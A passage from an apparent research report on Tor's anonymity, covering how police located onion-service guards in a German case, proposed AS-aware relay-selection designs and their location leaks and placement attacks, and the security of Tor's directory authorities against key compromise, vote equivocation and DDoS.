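The calculation is approximate because the relays next to the guard come from a fixed set of four. As the service replaces its chains, the figure approaches 75%, the probability that the guard is in the group. If the guard is outside the group, the group cannot complete the attack from its own relays until the service changes its guard.

Constantinides and Rahimi suggest that services keep their introduction points but rebuild the rest of the chain about every ten minutes, which would force an observer to start again each time. They acknowledge that they have not shown that ten minutes is short enough.

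### The German investigation

On 9 September 2024, the German public broadcaster NDR asked the Tor Project about evidence that police had located the guards of onion services and identified the people behind them. Fernandes (2024) published the claims a week later in *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services*. According to the reporter, the police had used timing analysis and long-term monitoring of Tor relays in data centres, and the cases dated from at least the third quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2021. The programmes Panorama and STRG_F broadcast the story on 18 September.

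Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, reviewed some of the documents and summarised the public findings in *Law enforcement undermines Tor* (2024). One investigation produced four successful identifications. Two involved users of Ricochet, a messenger that runs over onion services. Daniel Moßbrucker, one of the reporters, said that the other two involved ordinary onion services of the current type. Linow and Muno report in *Dark web* (2024) that police tracked down an operator of Boystown, a platform for child sexual abuse material, in 2021. He received a prison sentence of several years in December 2022, but it was not yet final when Security Affairs covered the case in September 2024.

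Timing analysis led the police to a guard, but a guard's address doesn't identify its users. A Frankfurt court therefore ordered the internet provider Telefónica to report every customer who connected to that relay, for up to three months. The police had their answer within days. Marx argues that German law gives no basis for such an order, while Telefónica says it had to comply. The provider reportedly deleted uninvolved customers' data without passing it on, but Marx finds it unclear how it could have known which customers were uninvolved without already knowing the suspect.

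In this case a state watched relays and then compelled a company on its own territory. It is unclear how much help it had from abroad. Marx describes a suspected joint operation, known as Liberty Lane, by the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and perhaps others. In an American criminal case, the prosecution said the British had supplied a tip that certain IP addresses had visited certain Tor sites. That would be a partner passing on its own findings, the kind of help that added most to the large adversary's reach in the treaty study. The defence cited internal emails from 2018 about "guard research" and claimed that American agents had done more than receive the tip. But a defence filing is not a neutral source, and the Tor Project called talk of a joint operation speculation.

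The Tor Project replied with *Is Tor still safe to use?*, which was more reassuring than the reports. From the limited information it had, the Tor Project believed the police had fully identified one user of a long-retired version of Ricochet. That version lacked vanguards, the fixed sets of relays that make a service's guard harder to find. This may explain the Ricochet cases, but not the two ordinary onion services that Moßbrucker mentioned. Marx's account deserves more weight on the number of cases because he had seen some of the documents and the Tor Project had not.

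Both sides agreed that the risk to ordinary web users was small. Marx told Linow and Muno he saw no evidence of danger to people who only browse with Tor Browser, and that the method took great effort and had apparently worked in only a few cases. Moßbrucker explained that timing analysis works best when a service has little traffic. A little-used whistleblowing site that suddenly receives a large file is therefore an easier target than a busy website.

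### Did the attackers have to find the guard first?

In February 2025, five months after the story, Perry claimed that every successful real-world traffic analysis attack had depended on finding the guard or on similar local information. The German case fits this claim. The police identified the guard before Telefónica could identify the customer, and without the guard they would have had no list of connections to ask for.

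A participant in a forum discussion of *Is Tor still safe to use?* distinguished between two ways to find a guard. An attacker can get their own relay next to the guard, which vanguards are meant to prevent, or watch much of the network and find the guard by observing traffic, which vanguards do little to stop. The experiment by Constantinides and Rahimi supports the distinction, because the observer in their tests got past a vanguard that was next to the guard.

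The method the German police used is unclear. The broadcaster's inquiry described monitoring relays in data centres, but Paganini (2024) reported in *Tor Project responded to claims that law enforcement can de-anonymize Tor users* that the authorities ran their own servers. Vanguards would have made the attack harder if the police relied on their own relays, but updating Ricochet might not have been enough protection if they monitored other people's.

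Perry's claim is also less informative about onion services than about web users. Anyone who traces an onion service relay by relay reaches the guard just before the service itself, so finding the guard is part of the attack rather than a separate condition for it. For web users, an observer could in principle match traffic at the two ends without knowing the guard beforehand.

The 2014 attack on onion-service users is a possible exception, because the attackers waited for users to choose one of their relays as a guard rather than searching for anyone's guard. Perry could reply that the attackers used a hidden signal, which is a different method from matching the timing of ordinary traffic.

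The known cases are a biased sample because they come from leaks, court files and relays that somebody noticed. According to the defence in the American case that Marx describes, the prosecution claimed not to know how anyone had recovered the hidden IP address. An agency that could match both ends of a circuit without first finding the guard would have good reason to keep that secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that no agency has done this.

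## Can Tor users choose routes that avoid a common observer?

A Tor client can take carriers into account when it chooses relays, though it cannot control how those carriers route its traffic. In the earlier example, Northline was on both sides of a circuit through Birch and Elm. A client with this information could have kept Birch and picked an exit that reached the website through another carrier. Researchers call this AS-aware path selection and have built and tested several versions since 2012, but Tor has not adopted any.

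### What each design avoids

LASTor, which Akhoondi, Yu and Madhyastha presented in 2012, is designed to avoid circuits with the same AS on both sides. It also uses the relays' locations to shorten the route. Astoria, a client that Nithyanand and colleagues built, checks routes in both directions and can treat all the networks of one owner or one country as a single observer. Both designs have to choose relays separately for each destination, because the route from exit to website depends on the website.

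DeNASA's guard rule and Counter-RAPTOR avoid this by changing only how the client picks its guard. A DeNASA client won't use any guard it would reach through Telia or Level 3, which were then the two ASes most often in a position to correlate Tor traffic. *Counter-RAPTOR* (2017) addresses hijacks by having the client estimate, for each guard, what share of the internet's ASes would fail to hijack its traffic, and weigh that share against the guard's bandwidth.

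Trust-aware path selection (TAPS), the design in *Avoiding The Man on the Wire*, uses probabilities instead of a list of suspects. Someone the user trusts, such as the Tor Project, publishes an estimate of how likely each adversary is to be watching each place. Under one such policy, a single adversary has a 10% chance of watching each company that runs ASes or exchange points, and a 2% to 10% chance of controlling each relay family. If the route to a guard crosses three companies and the guard's family has a 5% chance of being hostile, the probability that nobody is watching is

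0.9³ × 0.95 ≈ 69%.

The client scores all guards this way and randomly picks one of the best, weighted by bandwidth. It then scores exits by the chance that the adversary could watch both sides.

| Design | What it tries to avoid | What the client needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| LASTor | One AS on both sides, counting only traffic towards the website | Relay locations and routes for each destination |
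| Astoria | One AS, owner or state on both sides, in either direction | Routes both ways for each destination |
| DeNASA | Two suspect ASes between user and guard | Routes to guards |
| Counter-RAPTOR | Guards that are easy to hijack | How well each guard resists hijacks, as seen from the user's network |
| TAPS | Whichever observers the trust policy describes | The policy, and routes for groups of users and destinations |
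| CLAPS | Faults in Counter-RAPTOR and DeNASA | The user's location |

Gegenhuber and colleagues describe the later CLAPS (client-location-aware path selection) as an attempt by Rochet and colleagues to fix the earlier designs.

### How Astoria chooses a circuit

1. When the browser asks for a connection, the client looks up the destination's AS in a 9-megabyte table on the user's own machine, so no outside service learns the destination. If a circuit is already serving that AS, the client reuses it.
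2. Otherwise it lists its three guards and roughly 1,000 exits. It predicts the routes in both directions between itself and each guard, and between each exit and the destination.
3. It discards every pair of guard and exit that has an AS on both sides.
4. If any pairs remain, it draws one at random, with a probability proportional to the guard's capacity multiplied by the exit's.
5. If none remain, it spreads its circuits so that no single AS can watch too many of them.
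6. It picks the middle relay as Tor normally does.

The fifth step uses a linear program, a standard method for finding the best mix of choices under fixed constraints. Let P(i,j) be the probability of choosing guard i with exit j, and let X(i,j,A) be 1 if network A could watch both sides of that pair and 0 if not. The client finds the probabilities that make z as small as possible, subject to

Σ P(i,j) × X(i,j,A) ≤ z for every network A.

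Suppose one AS could watch any circuit through the first or second of three guards, and another AS could watch any circuit through the third. If the client used the guards equally, the first AS could watch two thirds of its circuits. The program instead assigns a quarter of the circuits to each of the first two guards and half to the third. Each circuit can still be watched by one of the two ASes, but neither AS can watch more than half of them. The client ignores relay capacity in this case.

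Nithyanand and colleagues repeated their tests from ten countries with Astoria in place of the ordinary client:

| Who is watching | Circuits exposed, ordinary Tor | Circuits exposed, Astoria |
|---|---|---|
| A single AS | 40% | 2% |
| Several ASes with the same owner | 42% | 5% |
| All ASes operating in the user's country | 85% | 25% |

The median page took 8.3 seconds to load with Astoria, up from 5.9 with the ordinary Tor client. The ordinary client builds circuits in advance, but Astoria often has to wait until it knows the destination, and then needs time to predict routes.

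The security figures are optimistic because the researchers used the same route predictions to choose circuits and to judge them. The 2% therefore measures how often Astoria failed to find a pair that it predicted would be safe. The researchers also judged each circuit separately, although a single web page may need several. An AS might see a page's first request between the exit and the website, then see the user connect to a different guard on another circuit for the same page. By matching the two, it can identify the user even though neither circuit has a common observer.

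*Avoiding The Man on the Wire* simulated visits to 2,573 popular websites from 389 networks. Astoria built a median of eight circuits per site. For the median combination of network and website, 3% of visits were open to ordinary correlation and 20% to this attack across circuits. Using a single guard would prevent the attack across circuits, but would also leave Astoria with fewer safe pairs of relays to choose from.

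### The map may be wrong

*Holding all the ASes* (Nithyanand, Singh and colleagues, 2016) compared simulated routes with traceroutes for 225 pairs of exit and destination networks. The simulation overestimated the number of ASes on the route in 80% of cases, which can make a client reject safe relays. It missed ASes on the route in 40% of cases, which can make a client accept unsafe relays. Ignoring return traffic, as LASTor does, made circuits to 17% of websites look safe when they were not.

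The same researchers built another client, Cipollino, which uses measured routes where it can and checks hourly for signs of hijacks. Its map included every AS on 84% of test routes, compared with 60% for the simulation. But it had measurements for only 23% of the routes between users and guards and 29% of those between exits and websites, so it simulated the rest.

In their tests, 1.4% of websites loaded over at least one exposed circuit with Cipollino, 11% with Astoria and 57% with ordinary Tor. Cipollino was also faster than Astoria, because it builds circuits in advance and looks for a safe one among them. Its median page load took 1.6 seconds longer than ordinary Tor's. The researchers again judged the circuits using the client's own map, so the true share of exposed websites was probably higher.

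Even with an accurate map of the network, a guard chosen for one location may be less safe after the user moves. A Counter-RAPTOR client picks a guard based on how well the connection from the user's first location resists hijacks, then keeps that guard for months. *Tempest* (Wails, Sun and colleagues, 2018) simulated users of such clients travelling between countries, based on check-ins from the social networks Foursquare and Gowalla. Averaged over 50 large ASes, the median chance that an AS could hijack the connection to the guard at least once was 50% or 58% for users who stayed in one country, depending on the dataset. It rose to about 68% after a single move and above 90% for some users who visited more than ten countries.

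Travel also puts ordinary Tor users at more risk, because each new location adds carriers on the way to the guard. The median chance that one of these large ASes was on the route at least once was 2.8% for people who stayed in one country and twice that for people who visited three.

### The choice reveals where the user is

If users in different networks choose relays differently, their choices are evidence of which network they are in. The family and subnet rules can similarly reveal a user's guard, but AS-aware rules can also reveal the user's internet provider.

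Suppose clients follow a rule like DeNASA's and avoid any guard they would reach through Northline. Suppose also that a fifth of users can reach only a few guards without Northline, and that these "rare guards" are in seldom-used networks and have 10% of guard capacity. The other users can reach every guard without Northline, so they pick a rare guard 10% of the time.

An observer who learns that someone has a rare guard can raise the probability that this user is in the first group from 20% to

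0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If the client chooses its guards independently and the observer learns of a second rare guard, the probability rises to 96%. Tor clients now have two guards by default, so an observer may not have to wait for the client to replace one before learning of a second.

Wails and colleagues ran this calculation for DeNASA with 55,244 possible user networks. They searched for the networks whose users an observer could locate fastest, and tested ten. After the observer had identified two guards, its uncertainty about the user's network averaged below 4 bits for all ten, equivalent to fewer than 16 equally likely networks. After three guards, the median was 1 bit, equivalent to two networks. Most users would be harder to locate than these, but users can't easily tell which group they are in.

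Astoria reveals more, because its choice of exit also depends on the user's location. *Avoiding The Man on the Wire* describes an attack in which a hostile website makes the browser fetch files from servers in many networks and records which exit the client uses for each. The attacker also runs four fast relays to discover the client's guards. Clients pick one of these relays as the middle relay 3.3% of the time. After 300 destinations, the attacker knew all three guards in 94% of simulations. In those cases, it could narrow the user's network from 389 possibilities to the equivalent of fewer than 16, and after 1,000 destinations to fewer than six. The browser can open these connections in parallel, so the attack might take only seconds.

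Nithyanand and colleagues had considered a weaker version of this attack and thought the risk was negligible. They estimated that a hostile relay would have to be in the middle of about six to ten of a user's circuits to the same destination before it could identify both networks. For a relay that clients choose 0.7% of the time, they put the probability at about one in nine trillion or less (0.007⁶). But that is the chance of being in six circuits out of six, and a client that built 1,000 circuits to the same destination would use the relay about seven times on average. Their calculation also left out an attacker who runs the website and can see every exit without being in the circuit.

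A user's AS may have millions of customers, so learning it does not identify the user directly, but it shows the attacker which provider to hack or take to court. In the German investigation, once the police knew the guard, they needed only one provider's records to identify a suspect.

### Attackers can go where the rule sends users

If a client prefers relays in certain places, attackers have a reason to rent servers there. Suppose Tor's guards have a total capacity of 100 units, 10 of them in seldom-used networks, and an attacker adds 5 units in one of those networks. The attacker then has 5 of the 105 units of total guard capacity, but 5 of the 15 units in seldom-used networks.

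| How the client chooses | Chance that a given guard is the attacker's | Chance that at least one of two guards is |
|---|---|---|
| By bandwidth alone | 5 ÷ 105 = 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Only guards that avoid Northline | 5 ÷ 15 = 33.3% | 55.6% |

The rule makes a user who is trying to avoid Northline, a carrier that may not be hostile, seven times more likely to choose a guard relay run by the attacker. The attacker pays nothing extra for this.

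Researchers call this a guard placement attack. According to Gegenhuber and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed that such weaknesses remained in Counter-RAPTOR, DeNASA and LASTor. Nithyanand and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in Astoria. In some Chinese and Iranian networks, users have no safe pair of relays for certain websites. If an attacker added a pair that passed Astoria's test, and the client accepted the attacker's relay as one of its guards, the client would use that pair for every circuit to those websites because no other pair would pass. The attacker could then watch both ends.

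TAPS makes relays earn trust over time. Its example policy adds up the uptime of all the relays in a family, so large families gain trust faster. Under the policy's formula, a family with one always-online relay has a 6% chance of being hostile, while a family of ten such relays has a 2.7% chance. A patient attacker with money could therefore buy a good score by running many relays and honestly declaring them as one family, then watch traffic from a position that the policy recommends.

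Astoria also exposes its users to more relays, which raises the chance that one of them is hostile. It used 3,104 different relays to load 200 websites from each of ten countries, while ordinary Tor used 623 and Cipollino used 786 when it kept four circuits ready.

### Rare routes have little room

Choosing relays by bandwidth sends traffic where there is capacity. Most of that capacity is in popular networks, so a rule that steers users away from those networks leaves them with much less of it.

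In the earlier example, before the attacker arrives, suppose that guards have a total capacity of 100 units and carry 50 units of traffic. The fifth of users who avoid Northline send all 10 of their units through the rare guards. The other users send a tenth of their 40 units, or 4 units, through the rare guards too. The rare guards then have to carry 14 units with a capacity of 10, even though half of the total guard capacity is unused.

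If the other users did not use the rare guards, the load would return to 10 units, which would solve the capacity problem. But anyone with a rare guard would then certainly be in the group that avoids Northline, so the location leak would be complete.

LASTor's designers reported better performance than ordinary Tor, but they had requested only the headers of web pages. According to Nithyanand and colleagues, Wacek and colleagues later simulated full page loads and found that LASTor's throughput was 70% lower than ordinary Tor's because it ignored relay capacity. Astoria and Cipollino consider capacity when they have a safe choice, and the relays they chose in tests had bandwidths similar to those of relays chosen by an ordinary client. Those tests involved individual clients on a network where everyone else still used Tor's normal rule, so they cannot show what would happen if everyone switched.

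### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to limit how far a rule can move a relay's chance of selection away from its share of bandwidth. If the client in the example may at most double a relay's normal chance, the attacker's chance of becoming a given guard falls from 33.3% to 9.5%. The leak also shrinks, because each rare guard an observer discovers only doubles the odds that the user is avoiding Northline, instead of multiplying them by seven. The load on the rare guards stays well within their capacity.

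This limit removes most of the protection against Northline. The rare guards, including the attacker's, can now receive at most 28.6% of these users' choices (2 × 15 ÷ 105). For the other 71.4%, the client has to accept a guard behind Northline. A looser limit would avoid Northline more often, but it would restore some of the attacker's advantage and reveal more about the user.

Gegenhuber and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues also proposed simple defences against their own attacks, and that Rochet and colleagues designed CLAPS after showing that a few connections could reveal a user's location under Counter-RAPTOR or DeNASA. Anyone designing such a defence still has to decide how much protection to give up.

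TAPS limits the leak by grouping locations. It divides the internet into 200 clusters, with a median of about 11 million addresses each, and every client behaves as if it were at its cluster's representative location. In simulations with the policy described above, users in one popular American network had about a 40% chance of being exposed at least once in a week, compared with 70% on ordinary Tor. These figures depend on the policy's assumption that each company has a 10% chance of being compromised. In a separate test, some settings slowed the network only slightly, and for less than 5% of users.

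Clusters work well until they are updated, because an observer who knows a user's old and new clusters can rule out every network that was not in both. When Wails and colleagues recalculated the clusters with new routing data, many networks changed groups. The median network shared its first cluster with 444 others, but after one update it shared both clusters with only 27 others. After six rounds of clustering, 49% of networks had a sequence of clusters that no other network shared. The simulation updated the clusters monthly, while TAPS's designers had suggested about every six months, so the leak would take longer in practice. But waiting longer between updates leaves clients with older routing data, and more networks may change groups each time.

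*RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) proposes a newer approach that ignores clients' locations. Clients would favour guards whose addresses have a valid route origin authorisation, a signed record of which AS may announce them. Networks that check these records can reject many false announcements. All clients can apply the same preference, so their choice of guard does not reveal where they are. If such guards had 80% of guard capacity, choosing only from them would raise a relay's chance of selection by at most a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8), which leaves little for an attacker to exploit. However, signed records do not prevent observation by a carrier like Northline, which is on the route legitimately.

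### Why Tor has not adopted these rules

In August 2018, Nathaniel Suchy suggested on a Tor mailing list that clients avoid using two relays from the same AS, or perhaps the same region, in one circuit. This would have been much simpler than Astoria because it compares only relay locations and needs no map of routes. In *Protecting Tor Circuit path selection from correlation attacks by an autonomous system*, teor, then one of Tor's developers, explained why even this is difficult.

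teor's main objection was that someone would have to authenticate the AS data and distribute it to clients. Otherwise Tor's security would depend on an outside supplier, who could influence which relays people use by changing the data. The subnet rule avoids this problem because each relay's address is already in the consensus.

teor considered country data worse, because it often mixes a relay's physical location with where its hosting company is registered, and nobody validates it. Researchers would also have to work out which threats it could help with before Tor could choose a default. teor rejected machine learning as easy to manipulate and hard to update, and warned that using unverified contact details would give attackers new ways to attack. teor's favorite suggestion was to treat relays that share an unusual port as one family, because the directory authorities already verify ports.

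The volume of data is a smaller obstacle than deciding who would vouch for it. Cipollino needs 5 to 15 megabytes of routing updates per user each day. At the upper figure, two million daily users would need 30 terabytes a day, or an average of about 2.8 gigabits per second. That is 0.4% of the 694 gigabits per second that Tor's relays advertised in 2022. But each user would need up to 450 megabytes a month, which is a burden on an expensive or censored connection.

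teor's reply was one developer's view rather than a formal decision, but Tor's later plans have moved further away from AS-aware selection. Perry's proposal 354 would drop most of the existing restrictions because of what they leak, and Perry considers networks weaker observers than relays. A developer who accepts both arguments has little reason to add a rule that leaks more in order to avoid the weaker observer. The case for AS-aware selection is stronger if carriers can match flows accurately on a large scale, which researchers have not settled.

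### Moving the relays instead

Another option is to keep the clients' rules for choosing relays and spread the relays over more networks. Since every client would still choose by bandwidth, its choices would not reveal its location. An attacker who placed relays in a seldom-used network would get traffic only in proportion to those relays' bandwidth.

Adding relays is not enough to let Tor users avoid a common observer. Nithyanand and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2015, the number of relays grew to nearly 250% of its initial level and their capacity to more than 3,000%, but the number of ASes hosting them grew only to 160%. The share of web circuits exposed to some AS rose from 38% to 41%. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of exits rose, but the number of ASes hosting them fell from 275 to 222.

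Wang and Cho propose a method for deciding where new relays should go. It starts with a budget and a list of networks that could host relays, and aims to minimise the highest dependence score of any carrier. Finding the best arrangement would take too much computation, so they suggest a greedy heuristic, which takes the best single step each time:

1. Find the carrier with the highest score.
2. Add a relay in whichever candidate network would lower that score the most.
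3. Recalculate the scores and repeat until the budget runs out.

Adding relays that avoid a common carrier has not yet been fully evaluated, but simple arithmetic shows how much new capacity it could need. Suppose the carrier Northline handles traffic for exits with 60 of the network's 100 units of exit weight. Adding ten units that avoid Northline would lower its share only to 54.5% (60 ÷ 110). To halve its share to 30% this way, operators would have to double the network's exit weight. Moving 30 existing units to other carriers would also halve it, without any new capacity.

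This suggests that persuading a few large operators to move or divide their relays could do more than recruiting many small operators. For example, the charity whose relays gave SURF its high score might have prevented this by spreading them over more networks. But operators tend to choose well-connected networks, and other networks may be slower, more expensive or less willing to host an exit.

Lowering the highest score also does not necessarily protect users from correlation. A carrier with a high score for exits and almost none for guards can link few circuits. The heuristic might use its whole budget on that carrier even if another, with moderate scores on both sides, is more dangerous. It would be better to target the carrier most likely to be on both sides, but which carrier that is depends on where users and websites are, and relay operators cannot control that.

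## Does what holds for relays hold for keyholders?

Relays don't approve anything, but Tor's nine directory authorities work much like keyholders. They jointly sign the consensus, the hourly list of relays, and a client accepts the list only if at least five of them have signed it. An attacker who controls five authorities can therefore give clients a list made up entirely of the attacker's own relays, and stopping five from signing is enough to block the list.

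### How nine authorities produce one list

Voting takes ten minutes, in four rounds of 150 seconds. Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, worked out the rules from Tor's source code:

1. Each authority sends the others its vote, which lists the relays it knows and their properties.
2. An authority that has not received someone's vote asks the rest for a copy.
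3. An authority with at least five votes computes the consensus, signs it and sends out the signature. The consensus includes a relay if at least five votes do. Most of the relay's properties follow the most common opinion, and its bandwidth is the median of the measurements.
4. The authorities ask one another for missing signatures, and publish the consensus if it has at least five.

Each authority has two keys, as arma (2014) explained in *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*. A long-term key stays offline and certifies a signing key, which the server uses every hour until it expires. Someone who breaks into the server can therefore steal only the signing key.

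Volunteers run the authorities. According to a reply under arma's post, these volunteers are individuals and groups that Tor trusts but the Tor Project does not control. Nobody can become an authority just by setting up a server, because the Tor software contains a fixed list of them. In 2014 arma wrote that the nine were in the United States and Europe, while in 2026 Dejaeghere and colleagues described them as scattered across the globe. Neither description is detailed enough to show whether one carrier or hosting company serves several of them.

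### When several keys fail together

In May 2008 Tor had six authorities, and four had to sign. That month Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, announced that a bug in its encryption software had made the keys it generated easy to guess. arma warned that at least three of the six authorities had such keys, though nobody had broken in and the operators had not conspired.

According to *The Debian OpenSSL flaw* (arma, 2008), an attacker with three keys could have voted to mark every relay but their own as unusable. A fourth authority would still have had to sign the result, and everyone would have received the same suspicious list. With four keys, the attacker could have forged a consensus and shown it only to a few targets, which would have been very hard to detect.

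The same bug affected half of the authorities but about 300 of the 1,500 to 2,000 relays, or 15% to 20%. An eavesdropper near the user could read a circuit's traffic only if all three of its relays had weak keys. If clients had picked relays without regard to bandwidth, this would have been true of 0.3% to 0.8% of circuits. In a large network, operators' different choices of software limit the damage from any one bug, but a group of six is too small to rely on that.

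Shared software is still common among relays. Most of the 26 operators whom Dejaeghere and colleagues interviewed in early 2026 used Debian or its offshoot Ubuntu. A few had chosen FreeBSD or OpenBSD to make the network more diverse, but one participant said that the same volunteer maintains the Tor packages for both systems.

Replacing the weak keys also took time. New software in mid-May stopped trusting them, but older clients still trusted these keys, which an attacker could guess. To keep those clients working, the authorities signed with both old and new keys until 30 June, as arma wrote that day.

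In January 2010 the Tor Project disclosed that intruders had broken into two of the authorities, which by then numbered seven. The intruders were two short of the four signatures needed. They apparently didn't realize what the servers were, and used their bandwidth to attack other targets. The long-term keys were stored elsewhere, but the signing keys would have remained valid until April and May, according to a technical follow-up from the Tor Project (2010). The project therefore replaced the long-term keys too and told users to upgrade.

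One of the two machines also hosted the repositories for Tor's source code. The Tor Project found no sign of tampering, but an intruder who altered the code unnoticed might have reached both clients and authorities without needing any more signatures. A shared software source is one example of a common point of control, which is a state, company or supplier that can see, compel or disable several formally independent parties.

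A software bug can also divide honest authorities. *Towards Modernising Data Collection and Archive for the Tor Network* (2018) mentions a bug in July of that year that made five authorities vote one way and four another. The authorities still reached a consensus, but with only the minimum five signatures.

### One dishonest authority may be enough

Luo, Bhat and colleagues showed that the real threshold can be lower than the stated one. Suppose eight honest authorities split four to four over whether to list a relay. A ninth, dishonest authority sends four of them a vote for the relay and the other four a vote against it. The first four count five votes in favour and sign a list with the relay. The others count only four and sign a list without it. The dishonest authority signs both lists, so each has five valid signatures.

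It can then show the public one list and give the other to a chosen victim whose client asks it for the consensus. Nobody can rule out from Tor's archives that this has happened, because the only trace on the public list would be a few missing signatures. The researchers reported the flaw in April 2022. In August 2023 Tor added their monitor, which fetches the consensus from every authority and compares the versions. The monitor can reveal an attack, but preventing one would require a new voting procedure.

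### A seizure that did not happen and an outage that did

On 19 December 2014 arma warned that someone might try to disable Tor within days by seizing directory authorities. He did not name his source, and wrote that he knew few details beyond those he had published. The authorities hold no records of what users do, so seizing them would not help identify anyone's past activity. If four of the nine disappeared, the other five could carry on, although new users might wait longer to connect. An attacker with five unexpired signing keys could forge a consensus.

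The Tor Project had first planned to wait quietly, but decided a public warning was better. If even one authority was seized, it planned to release software that no longer trusted that authority, so that an attacker could not collect keys one by one. On 31 December, harmony (2014) reported in *Tor Weekly News* that the threat had not materialised and that several other incidents that month appeared unrelated. It is unknown whether the publicity deterred anyone, since there may never have been a plan to seize any authorities.

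An attacker can block the vote without seizing anything. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* that the authorities exchange votes only in the first two rounds. An attacker who floods five of them with junk traffic for those 300 seconds leaves the rest with four votes, one too few. The researchers tested this in a simulated network by cutting the bandwidth of five authorities to imitate the flood. With 8,000 relays to list, each authority needed about 10 megabits per second, and earlier research suggests that a flooded server has only 0.5 megabits per second left.

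They estimated that an attacker would need 240 megabits per second against each authority, at a price of $0.00074 per megabit per second for an hour. Stopping one vote would then cost

240 × $0.00074 × 5 authorities × 5/60 of an hour ≈ $0.074,

or $53.28 for every vote in a month. By the paper's account, clients stop using a consensus three hours after its creation. Three failed votes in a row, at a total cost of about 22 cents, could therefore start an outage.

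The price is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the authorities' connection speeds and on costs from an earlier study, but the threat is real. In January 2021 a flood of requests for the consensus pushed one authority's traffic above 400 megabits per second, and Tor was unavailable for several hours.

The researchers designed a procedure that waits for the flood to end. It tolerates only two dishonest or broken authorities, instead of the current design's four, because a protocol that cannot rely on messages arriving in time needs more than two thirds of its members to be honest. The researchers told the Tor Project about the problem in December 2024 and had received no direct reply when they wrote the paper.

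### What it takes to misuse or block a threshold

In a k-of-n scheme, misuse requires capturing k keyholders, and blocking requires capturing n − k + 1, because that leaves fewer than k who can sign. In a five-of-nine scheme, both numbers are five.

Suppose that an attacker has an independent chance p of capturing each keyholder. The probability of capturing at least k is

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

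where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders from n. With n = 9, k = 5 and p = 5%, the result is about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

Now add a 1% chance that one actor can reach five of the nine at once, for example because they use the same hosting company. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000033 ≈ 1.0%,

which is about 300 times higher. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared weakness, so making each keyholder individually harder to capture would hardly reduce it.

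Both percentages are illustrative, but the Debian bug suggests that 1% is plausible. If each authority had been as likely as a relay to have weak keys, the chance of the bug affecting four of the six would have been 0.6% to 1.7%. For blocking, 1% is probably too low, because a flood seems to cost so little.

A higher threshold protects better against misuse but makes blocking easier. In the table, the shared actor is assumed to reach exactly five keyholders, and each of the others still has an independent 5% chance of being captured. The same percentages are used for forcing keyholders to sign and for preventing them from signing.

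| Signatures required | Keyholders needed to block | Misuse, independent capture only | Misuse, with shared actor | Blocking, independent capture only | Blocking, with shared actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.0001% | 0.19% | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | under 0.00001% | 0.014% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | under 0.00001% | under 0.00001% | 37% | 38% |

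Requiring seven signatures instead of five makes misuse about 70 times less likely and roughly doubles the risk of blocking. The higher threshold reduces misuse this much only because the shared actor can compromise no more than five keyholders. If all nine keyholders used one supplier's software and the supplier had a 1% chance of being hostile, the risk of misuse would be at least 1% at every threshold.

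### Being watched and being made to act

A relay fails its user when someone watches its traffic, which a carrier or hosting company can do from outside. To misuse a threshold scheme, an attacker needs keyholders' signatures. A carrier that sees a keyholder's signed approval can delay or drop it but cannot use it to sign something else. The share of Tor circuits a carrier can observe therefore doesn't indicate how easily it could misuse a keyholder scheme. That share is a little more relevant to blocking, because a carrier that serves several keyholders might be able to cut them off.

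The number of parties also matters differently for relays and keyholders. An observer who can see both ends of a circuit can link the user to the destination, however many relays are in between. With keyholders, each additional required signature makes misuse harder, provided the attacker cannot get it from the same source as the others.

Most of Tor's thousands of relays are run by people nobody has vetted, and clients keep picking new ones. If a relay disappears, its users pick another. Keyholders are few and stay in place, so someone can check who they are and what they have in common. But attackers can do the same research and may have years to act on it. Each keyholder who drops out also makes blocking easier.

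Tor's authorities show the risk of being easy to find. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014), a study of internet censorship in China, noted that their addresses were fixed in Tor's source code, so a censor could prevent direct connections to Tor by blocking nine addresses. According to the Tor Project's specifications, the software now also comes with a list of other servers that hold the consensus.

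Keyholders have an advantage over relay operators when a court order is secret. A court can tell a hosting company to record a relay's traffic without the operator knowing. A keyholder who has to approve each action in person will at least learn of the demand, and may be able to refuse, delay or raise an alarm. This advantage depends on the law and on the keyholder's courage, and it disappears if someone else can use the key. In 2008, for example, an attacker could have worked out the authorities' weak keys without contacting any of their operators.

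Publicity can make secret misuse harder. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) questions whether nine servers are enough protection against states, and suggests that many ordinary relays should also sign each consensus. An attacker with five stolen keys would then have to involve many witnesses to show a forged list to even one victim. The witnesses would only have to make sure that the list did not stay secret, not judge whether it was correct.

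### Which findings carry over

The finding that carries over most directly from relays to keyholders is that a rule based only on the number of parties fails when one actor secretly controls several of them, because the probabilities of compromise multiply only if the parties are independent.

Location is weak evidence of independence for keyholders, as it is for relays. A keyholder in Frankfurt may depend on an American employer, cloud provider or software company. Adding members doesn't necessarily add diversity either, as the growth in Tor's exit relays showed. A scheme that grew from five of nine keyholders to eight of fifteen would gain little if all the new keyholders used the same host as the old ones. A reply under the 2014 warning also pointed out that more authorities would not make Tor more robust, because they would have to communicate more and the voting process was already fragile.

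Other findings apply less strongly to keyholders. Undeclared families are a serious problem for Tor because anyone can add a relay. A hostile party that wanted to pose as five keyholders would have to pass five checks, which is harder but not impossible for a patient state or company.

Treaties may also add less to an attacker's power over keyholders than over relays. In the study of treaties and undersea cables, partners helped mostly by passing on what they could already see. Forcing a keyholder to sign is asking much more of another government, and is harder to keep secret. Blocking is easier to arrange, since each partner only has to switch off or detain a keyholder on its own territory.

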